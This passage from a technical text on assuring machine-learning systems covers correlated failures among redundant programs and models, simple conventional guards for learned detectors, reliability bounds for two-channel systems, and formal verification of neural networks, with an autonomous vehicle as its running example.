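Surprisingly, a few failures can help an assessor gain confidence in a system. A system whose results were perfectly correlated could not produce both successes and failures, so one isolated failure rules out perfect correlation. With enough further successes, the assessor's confidence can then approach certainty, though this requires a much longer test. However, if the assessor began with at least as much belief in positive correlation as in the system's reliability, and the few failures are isolated, the minimum confidence is zero however long the test continues.

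In this simple model, each result depends only on the one before, and the strength of the correlation is fixed, so the model would not describe a camera lens that slowly gets dirty. But it does show that assessors should work on making tests independent before extending them.

When the detector is tested on its own, the assessor can measure correlation between results because the test produces enough misses. If the detector misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles and the results are independent, only about one of those misses should come directly after another miss. If 60 of them do, the misses are coming in runs, and the assessor can look at what the obstacles in each run have in common. A vehicle that has completed its test without a failure provides no such evidence, so the assessor must judge from the test's design whether the results were independent.

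## Using several models and counting on them not to fail together

The vehicle might carry two obstacle detectors built by different teams and brake whenever either one reports an obstacle. Suppose each detector misses 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which just meets the vehicle's target. If they always miss the same obstacles, the second detector adds nothing, and the vehicle still misses 1% of obstacles.

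The result also depends on how the vehicle combines the reports. With three such detectors and a majority vote, the vehicle fails when at least two of them miss. Even if the misses are independent and each detector misses with probability p, the vehicle fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 3 in 10,000 when p = 0.01. Braking on any single report makes a miss less likely, but the vehicle then makes every detector's false stops.

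### Worn parts and design faults

Engineers routinely multiply failure probabilities for hardware that wears out. Butler and Finelli consider this reasonable for redundant computers that sit in separate cases, have their own power supplies, and are electrically isolated and shielded from their surroundings. A failing capacitor in one then cannot damage another. But independence is only an approximation when conditions vary. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on an earlier model of redundant hardware in which components are more likely to fail in some environments than in others. For example, two pumps that are both more likely to fail in hot weather will fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities predicts.

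Design faults are a bigger problem, because two copies of one program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. The usual remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 uses two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when the outputs of its two programs differed.

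If the versions failed independently, the benefit would be very large. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. With a majority vote and independent failures, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the independence assumption, they say, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

### The experiment with 27 programs

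Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before running on one million further inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already handled several million cases.

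On average, the programs failed with probability 0.0007 per input, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

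Pairs of programs varied greatly in how often they failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on all of those inputs, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the two failed independently. The programs in another pair failed 1,149 and 9,656 times but shared only 15 failures, close to the 11 expected by chance. An assessor who knew only each program's failure rate could not have told which of these pairs was prone to shared failures.

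Some of the students made the same mistakes even though they had worked separately and had not copied from each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its results. Others considered only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line.

#### The dispute over the result

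Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment reflected a casual programming process. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, the students who wrote them could use any method they liked, and the critics thought the testing inadequate. They expected a rigorous process to remove most of the shared faults. Their own six-version experiment had produced only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

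In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults does not test independence, because faults that look unrelated can cause failures on the same input. They also cite a NASA project, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which several universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics favoured. One of the critics took part in the analysis, which also rejected independence. The original result is therefore hard to blame on careless students, though all of these programs were small and none came from industry.

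The critics' better point about what counts as a failure was that a voter can at least detect the problem when three programs give three different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of flight control, but a slow vehicle can stop when its detectors disagree. This doesn't help if both detectors miss an obstacle, because both then report a clear path.

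Redundancy did improve reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three programs failed with an average probability of 0.00004, about 18 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the probability would have been roughly 0.000001. In the NASA project, redundancy reduced the failure probability from 0.006 to 0.0002. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that there is clear evidence of some improvement but no agreement about its size, and that the dependence in a particular system is hard to assess.

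### Why testing cannot establish independence at very low rates

Butler and Finelli argue that, at the low failure rates aviation requires, no experiment can show that a particular set of programs fails independently. A system of three programs with a majority vote fails whenever any two of them fail together, so each pair's rate of coincident failure must be no higher than the target failure rate for the whole system. Measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the system itself.

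In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, coincident failures would occur about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is one in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will most likely show none. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would understate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can refute independence when coincident failures are common enough to observe, but they cannot confirm it when those failures are much rarer.

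The example vehicle has a much looser target, a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. Its developers can measure this with 46,000 failure-free demands, the same number any other design would need, so they don't have to assume that the models fail independently.

### How hard inputs produce coincident failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that we should expect programs to fail on the same inputs even when the teams that write them have no influence on each other. Let h(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on x. Averaging h(x) over the operational profile gives p, the failure probability of a typical program.

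Now choose two teams separately. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability h(x) × h(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = average of h(x)² = p² + variance of h(x).

The last step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Variance is never negative, so the pair can do no better than independence predicts, and it matches that prediction only if practically every input is equally hard. This is because an obstacle that one detector has missed is probably a hard one, so the other detector is more likely to miss it too.

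Suppose the example detectors miss obstacles only from the same 5%, perhaps those seen at dusk, and each detector misses each of these with probability 0.2. One detector then misses 5% × 0.2 = 1% of all obstacles. Two detectors both miss 5% × 0.04 = 0.2%, which is 20 times both the vehicle's limit and the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all obstacles. The table extends the calculation to more detectors, assuming the vehicle brakes if any of them reports an obstacle.

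| Detectors | Missed per 10,000 if independent | If misses fall on 5% of obstacles | If all miss the same 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 100 |

Each detector has the same measured miss rate in all three columns, but two detectors are enough to meet the target in one column, four are needed in another, and no number is enough in the third. Majority voting can even increase the miss rate. If 1.25% of obstacles are so hard that each detector misses them with probability 0.8, one detector misses 1% of all obstacles and a majority vote among three misses 1.12%.

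Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the pairs the teams might produce. A particular pair may do better or worse, as Knight and Leveson's pairs did.

#### Choosing different methods on purpose

The formula assumes that both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to teams that use deliberately different methods, and show that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. Each method now has its own measure of difficulty, h₁(x) and h₂(x), and

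probability that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of h₁(x) and h₂(x).

Covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike variance, it can be negative, so, as Littlewood points out, a pair could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose each of two detectors has a hard group containing 5% of obstacles, and misses a fifth of that group and nothing else. If the groups don't overlap, the pair misses nothing. If the groups share half their members, the pair misses 2.5% × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.1% of obstacles, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the groups can share no more than 5% of their members. The developers might have good reasons to expect little overlap, but they are unlikely to be able to tell from those reasons whether it is 5% or 10%.

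### Coincident errors in learned models

Recent measurements show strong dependence between language models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two large collections of benchmark results and on a set of résumés the models rated. On the benchmarks, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those.

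Agreement was also stronger between more accurate models. This may be because better training removes the mistakes that are easy to avoid and leaves those on questions that are hard for every model. If obstacle detectors behave the same way, a second detector will add less protection as both improve.

A failure bound depends on how often models are wrong together, which is different from how often they agree when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports both for 15 models tested on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and on 1.6% of questions no model was right. With independent errors, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 3 questions in 100,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

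The best single model in this test answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, partly because the vote included weaker models. The vehicle can avoid this loss by braking on any single report. A legal assistant can't do the same, because nobody can tell which of several conflicting answers to accept.

The evidence from forecasting is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed the models' average. But some of their correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction.

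These figures come from models answering questions in text, so they cannot replace a measurement on obstacles. For perception, Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combined systems are more reliable than their individual members, but they add that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular case.

### Shared causes and hard cases

Two detectors can miss the same obstacles for several reasons, some easier to remove than others. If both teams trained on the same public images, both networks may miss whatever was absent from those images, such as wet pallets. If both teams bought labels from a company that treated low pallets as floor markings, both networks will have learned to ignore low pallets. If both networks shrink each picture to the same size before processing it, distant obstacles may disappear for both. Using different images, labels and network designs should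 reduce these shared misses.

Buying detectors from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the models' recorded features explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how much their errors agreed.

Some obstacles are hard to detect for any network that sees the same image. A camera may record almost no difference between a grey pallet and the grey wall behind it, and new training images cannot restore the missing information. Bloomfield and Rushby think some situations are hard to interpret, such as a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, which no test set is likely to include. They add that such cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers examine more of them.

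*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to distinguish shared errors caused by hard questions from those caused by similarities between models. It collected five answers from each model to each question in a science benchmark and paired every answer from one model with every answer from another. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. It then estimated how high this share should be, given how often each of the two models is wrong and how often the other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. A share above the estimate suggests that the two models have something in common that leads them to the same errors, beyond the difficulty of the questions. Developers could make a similar comparison with several obstacle detectors before choosing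 which two to install.

### Different sensors

A different kind of sensor can help detect obstacles that are hard to see in a camera image. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a pallet the same colour as the wall behind it can stand out because it is closer. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, different obstacles should be hard for each sensor. The two can still fail from a common cause, since thick fog can weaken both, and an overhanging shelf may hide an obstacle from both if they are mounted side by side.

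The software that combines the sensors can also fail. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The car switched priority between sensors, and its tracking software failed to determine where she was going. Because the radar and lidar had both detected her, a calculation based on the sensors' joint miss rate would not have included this failure.

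Bloomfield and Rushby say that better methods of combining sensors are now in use, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them. A simpler approach is for a safety system to ignore what an object is and put a wide margin around anything either sensor detects. This should avoid the confusion in the Uber case but cause more unnecessary stops.

### Claiming a rate for the pair

Developers can claim the failure rate they measure for the whole combination, with both detectors and the combining software facing the same obstacles under the operational profile. They cannot get this rate by multiplying the detectors' separate miss rates, however different the sensors are. Bloomfield and Rushby still think that engineers can gain modest confidence that failures are independent and can detect signs that they are not.

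Developers don't need a longer test to check whether two detectors' misses are independent. If one detector missed 100 of 10,000 obstacles in a test, they can count how many of those 100 the other detector also missed. It should be about one if the misses are independent. If it is 20, the pair's joint miss rate is about 0.2%.

If it missed none of the 100, the data support a joint miss rate of no more than about 4.6 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. That does not meet the vehicle's target of one in 10,000, although multiplying the two measured rates would have suggested that it did. It is still far below the 1.3% that the same test supports for one detector alone. To reach the target, the developers could extend the test or add a conventional component that stops the vehicle in some of the remaining cases.

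## Guarding the model with a simpler component

If a vehicle's learned detector misses too many obstacles, engineers can add a guard as well as, or instead of, a second detector. The guard is a small conventional program that repeatedly checks a safety condition and takes over from the detector and driving software if the vehicle violates it. Engineers then need a great deal of confidence in the guard and much less in the detector. Because the guard is simple, its developers may be able to argue that it contains no faults, which nobody can argue for the detector.

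### One cycle of a guard

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and has a radar that measures the distance to the nearest object in its path. The guard needs 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes, in which time the vehicle covers 1.5 metres, and braking takes another 8.3 metres. The vehicle can therefore stop in about 9.8 metres, and its engineers set the guard to act at 12. The guard runs ten times a second, and one cycle might go like this:

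1. The detector misses a pallet in the camera image, so the driving software asks to keep the same speed.
2. The guard reads the radar and the wheel speed and checks that both are plausible, for instance by comparing them with the previous readings.
3. It compares the distance to the nearest object, now 11.8 metres, with the limit of 12.
4. The distance is below the limit, so a switch disconnects the driving software and connects a backup controller, which can only brake.

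The vehicle stops about 2 metres short of the pallet. The guard does not use the detector's report or need to recognise a pallet. Engineers also need a rule for handing control back, since a vehicle close to the limit could otherwise switch between the two controllers many times a second.

Researchers described this design in 1998 as the "simplex architecture", and aviation now has a standard practice for it, ASTM F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers checks during operation as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions whose developers cannot produce the evidence DO-178C requires. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains two requirements from the draft of that edition. The guard must meet the assurance level that the guarded task would need, so if a failure of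 the task would be catastrophic, the guard needs the highest level. Every condition in which the learned component may operate must also have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developers must add it or forbid operation in that condition.

The standard's appendices work through two examples, a ground collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot, but give no service records for either. Nagarajan and colleagues also mention a 2016 study with preliminary results from trials of a guarded autopilot on manned and unmanned aircraft.

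The approved protection system at the Sizewell B reactor uses a similar principle, though without machine learning. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system also monitors the reactor, and either system can shut it down.

### Why these two probabilities can be multiplied

An assurance level isn't a failure rate, so meeting the aviation standard does not by itself give a bound for the guarded vehicle. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to get such a bound in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. The difficulty of assessing Sizewell B prompted their work.

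Call the complex component A and the simple one B. Let a be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and b the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only when A and B fail on the same demand. If B is fault-free, this never happens, so every system failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. This gives

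probability that the system fails ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × b = a × b.

The last step holds because imperfection is a permanent property of B's design and is the same on every demand. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore doesn't make the next demand any more likely to be hard. But if B fails on a particular demand, that suggests the demand is hard.

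For example, suppose 5% of obstacles appear at dusk, and detector A misses a fifth of those but no others, so it misses 1% of all obstacles. If detector B also fails only at dusk and has just failed on an obstacle, A's chance of missing that obstacle is 20%. If an engineer reports only that B has a fault somewhere in its code, A's chance of missing the next obstacle is still 1%, because the report doesn't make that obstacle more likely to appear at dusk.

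If the detector misses 1% of obstacles and there is a 1% doubt about the guard, the vehicle fails with probability at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which just meets its target. Making the same claim for two learned detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles would require measuring how often they fail together.

This result makes process evidence useful again, because that evidence can now support the belief that the guard is fault-free. The detector needs only a measured failure rate.

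The one in 10,000 figure is an average over two cases. If the guard is fault-free, which the assessor thinks 99% likely, the vehicle never fails in this way. If the guard has a fault, the vehicle may fail on as many as one demand in 100, and so may every other vehicle with the same guard. An operator with a thousand of these vehicles therefore can't expect a steady rate of one failure in 10,000 demands.

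A guard with an extremely small failure probability is almost as useful as a fault-free one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to such "quasi-perfect" guards in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If such a guard may fail once in a million demands, the bound for the vehicle rises by at most one in a million.

The value of b is still a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly analysed component, but they acknowledge that no one had experience assessing such probabilities. A single fault found in B during final testing or analysis would also undermine the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developers replace the whole component.

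### When doubts about the two are linked

The multiplication assumes that a and b are known numbers. But an assessor is uncertain about both, and the same discovery may change both estimates. For example, if the detector fails badly in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the company understood the site, and so trust the company's guard less.

Suppose the assessor thinks a and b are equally likely to be both 0.5% or both 1.5%. Each averages 1%, but their product averages 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. A shared misunderstanding could do far more damage. If both components follow a rule that only objects taller than 20 cm matter, and the site has dangerous objects 15 cm tall, neither will stop for them.

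Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both components makes the system certain to fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × a × b, which is slightly less than C + a × b.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with a British nuclear limit on claims about common causes. For the example vehicle, that raises the bound to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the doubt about the guard has to fall from 1% to 0.9% to meet the target. C also limits how low the bound can go for any such pair. If a and b are both one in 10,000, their product is 10⁻⁸, but the bound is still about 10⁻⁵. That is low enough for the vehicle but far from aviation's strictest targets.

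Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, requires no assumption about how the doubts are related. The assessor multiplies the two claims and adds the doubts about them, so confidence in the result is lower than confidence in either claim. An assessor who is 99% confident that a is below 1.3%, and 95% confident that b is below 0.7%, can be at least 94% confident that the vehicle fails on fewer than 0.91 demands in 10,000.

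Doubts about the two components may sometimes be independent. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood consider control programs that fail by finishing too late. Engineers measure the running time of the full-featured program, but they calculate the simpler program's longest possible running time from models of the code and processor. Burns and Littlewood argue that because these two kinds of evidence are so different, an error in one is only weak evidence of an error in the other. However, they assume that the deadlines are correct. A wrong deadline would affect both programs, so their calculation leaves out part of the shared doubt.

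### What the guard must cover

The guard counts as fault-free only if it responds correctly to every demand included in the claim. Suppose 5% of obstacles are too low for the radar to detect, a problem that improving the guard's code cannot fix. If the detector misses 1% of these, the vehicle will hit 5 obstacles in 10,000 from this group alone, five times its limit. If low obstacles are also hard to see in camera images and the detector misses 10% of them, the vehicle will hit 50 in 10,000.

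The guard's inputs must be trustworthy too. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because software meant to filter out false spikes in a sensor's readings used a poor algorithm. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no independently designed backup, and warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. Their calculation also leaves out hardware failures, which engineers have to add. If the example vehicle's radar is broken without anyone noticing for one hour in 1,000, and the detector misses 1% of obstacles in that hour, this adds 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, a tenth of the allowance.

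### When the guard itself has to perceive

The main objection to guards is that many of the most useful learned systems must perceive their surroundings to work, and their guards must too. A guard for a car has to locate pedestrians, and a guard for an automatic landing has to detect any truck on the runway. If only machine learning can do this, the guard has the same weakness as the system it protects.

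Bloomfield and Rushby separate perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, from action, which decides what to do about it. Conventional software can check an action fairly easily, for instance by calculating whether a planned path passes too close to a known object. But if the guard uses the main detector's picture, its calculation omits any pallet the detector missed. Giving the guard its own learned detector helps, but such a guard is almost certainly imperfect, so b is close to 1 and the two-channel bound is little better than a. The developers then have to measure how often the two components fail together, as they would for any pair of detectors.

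One reply is to give the guard a separate sensor whose readings can be interpreted without machine learning, like the radar on the example vehicle. Automatic emergency braking in cars can work this way, and American rules will require it on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Such a guard covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but did not help with sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention a classification that sorts human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. But they note that a car in the last second before a crash can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to know exactly how the danger arose.

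**Narrow operating conditions.** Developers can also limit the conditions each guard must handle. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assuring emergency braking for a "micro-ODD", a very small operational design domain such as forward collisions on highways at under 80 mph. A car could carry several guards and a selector that switches between them as conditions change. They expect the selector will probably need machine learning, though for a much simpler task than driving. This reduces the perception problem but doesn't remove it, because choosing the wrong guard can leave the car unprotected. The example vehicle, which stays on private roads at under 20 km/h, might need only one guard.

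Designers can sometimes change the task instead. For example, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to distinguish pedestrians from other traffic.

**Checkable outputs.** For some tasks, a conventional program can check an answer regardless of how the model produced it. For example, a model might write a program and a formal description of what the program should do. A verification tool could then look for cases where the two disagree, and developers can return any it finds to the model for another attempt. Checking works well for plans, schedules and some kinds of design. It does little for an obstacle detector, because the only way to check a report that the path is clear is to look at the path again.

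Together these replies make a good case for guarding slow vehicles on controlled sites, where stopping is safe and a simple sensor can detect nearly everything that matters. The case is weaker for cars in city traffic and for landing aircraft. A landing aircraft cannot stop, although a guard could trigger a climb if it detected the danger early enough.

#### Assuring the system or the model

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers and regulators should concentrate on assuring whole systems rather than the AI models inside them. They think training a language model to avoid bad outputs will always be imperfect, because the model has "huge numbers of individually rare defects". They want policymakers to require external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications, and they want developers to provide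 the connections these checks need.

The argument works for the example vehicle, which can keep its current detector if it has a suitable guard. But it supports a strict numerical bound only where a trustworthy check exists, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checks on systems built mostly from AI will probably need AI too.

### False alarms

A guard that can stop the vehicle can also stop it unnecessarily. If the guard checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million, it will cause an unnecessary stop about every 28 hours. The vehicle meets two obstacles an hour and the detector misses 1% of them, so the guard is needed only about once every 50 hours. Nearly two-thirds of its stops will therefore be false alarms.

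Littlewood and Rushby include these failures in a calculation of total risk, which multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes. Obstacles can be missed only when they appear, which is seldom, but false alarms can happen at any time. A false stop delays the example vehicle by a few seconds, or causes a collision if another vehicle is close behind. In an aircraft, a monitor that shuts down a faulty system turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so something else has to do that system's work.

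Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the guard less sensitive or by letting another component overrule it, but either change can remove the protection. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer generated correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger a warning.

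A less risky approach is to add a layer in front of the guard so that it intervenes less often. Nuclear plants often have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that corrects it when the plant approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby propose something similar for cars. The main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, which would make the emergency guard brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system that treats every unidentified object as dangerous could change lanes earlier. This middle layer doesn't need strong assurance because safety still depends on the guard.

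### Tasks without a simple guard

A simple guard needs a safety condition that a conventional program can evaluate. Nobody can write one for much of what people ask language models to do. Bloomfield and Rushby give programming, research and correspondence as examples of work where correctness is hard to specify and hard to check. There may also be no reliable way to analyse a strategic plan before someone tries it. Even in engineering, a model may produce a design so unusual, such as an aircraft with different left and right sides, that the simulator's results are no longer valid.

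General rules against harm do not solve the problem, because applying them takes judgement about the situation. For example, a guard cannot determine from a request to rewrite an essay whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. A second language model could estimate which is more likely, but it would be another learned component with unknown faults.

A person can act as the guard, and the ASTM standard allows a human backup. But people who supervise automation tend to ignore it or trust it completely, and a patient who asks a model for medical advice usually can't judge the answer. A human reviewer may catch many errors, but nobody could claim the reviewer is fault-free, so the a × b bound does not apply.

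Developers of such systems can still guard against particular failures. If a legal assistant invents a court case in 1% of its answers, a short program could look up every citation and block any answer that cites a case missing from an official database. If the database is complete and there is a 1% chance that the program is faulty, invented cases would get through in at most one answer in 10,000. The program would not detect an answer that cites real cases but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

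## Proving properties of the trained network

A formal proof can cover every image in a region, including ones that nobody has photographed, whereas a test on 46,000 images shows only how the obstacle detector handles those images. The proof establishes that for every input x in a region R, the network's output f(x) satisfies a condition C. R might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a pallet by at most two brightness levels (out of 256) in each pixel, and C might be that the network reports an obstacle. An assessor with such a proof knows that the network does not fail on any input in R, which reviewing the network's weights cannot establish.

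### Bounding a small network layer by layer

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Consider a network with two inputs, two such units and one output score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.8

The network reports an obstacle when y is above zero. Engineers want to prove that it does so whenever x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can carry these ranges through the layers:

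1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, so h₂ does too.
3. The lowest possible y combines h₂ = 1 with h₁ = 2, which gives −0.2.

This attempt fails because the range for y includes negative scores. But no input produces −0.2, since h₂ equals 1 only when x₁ is 1, and h₁ equals 2 only when x₁ is 2. The range includes −0.2 because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently.

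The verifier can recover some of it by splitting the region. For x₁ between 1 and 1.5, h₂ is at least 1 and h₁ is at most 1.5, so y is at least 0.3. For x₁ between 1.5 and 2, h₂ is at least 1.5 and h₁ is at most 2, so y is again at least 0.3. Together, these bounds prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. The verifier could also track each unit's value as a formula in the inputs instead of a range. Neither unit cuts anything off in this region, so y = 2x₂ + 0.8, which is at least 0.8.

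In a larger network, many units are positive for some inputs in the region and zero for others. The verifier can enclose such a unit's output between straight lines, which is fast but loosens the bounds, or treat the two cases separately, which is exact but can double the work, so thirty such units could produce about a billion cases. The best tools start with straight lines and split only where the bounds are too loose. Each attempt ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition) or a timeout.

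### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier to check properties of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. A property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others days, and a few never finished.

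These problems are now a standard exercise in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so in about a quarter of the problems the network breaks the stated rule for at least one input.

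Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, up from 16 groups the previous year. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

| Task | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
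|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advisories obey rules about the state of the aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Predictions stay stable, move in the right direction or fall in an expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
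| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Researchers propose the problems behind the 94% figure, and the teams vote on which ones belong in the main track. Some proposers leave out cases that simple methods can prove. The figure therefore does not mean that engineers could settle 94% of the problems they care about.

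The regions are often tiny, too. One region in the indoor recognition task covers a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the example vehicle travels in two millionths of a second at 5 metres per second. The task closest to obstacle detection uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one of the network's boxes would still mark the right object after small changes to the image.

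Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but their accuracy remains limited. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the winning tool proved that 66.0% would keep the right label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and may have faults. The organisers marked 94 answers from one tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 from another, nnenum, and one from the winner. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 proofs, 77 more than the winner. The scoring cannot show whether those 77 are right, because a reported proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the proposers had already removed images for which an intensive search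 had found a counterexample. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks.

A subtler problem is that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the processor in the vehicle rounds its results. For an input very close to the boundary between two answers, the network's answer can depend on the software version and the order of the calculations. Some tools allow for rounding, at least on certain hardware, so an assessor should check whether the chosen tool does.

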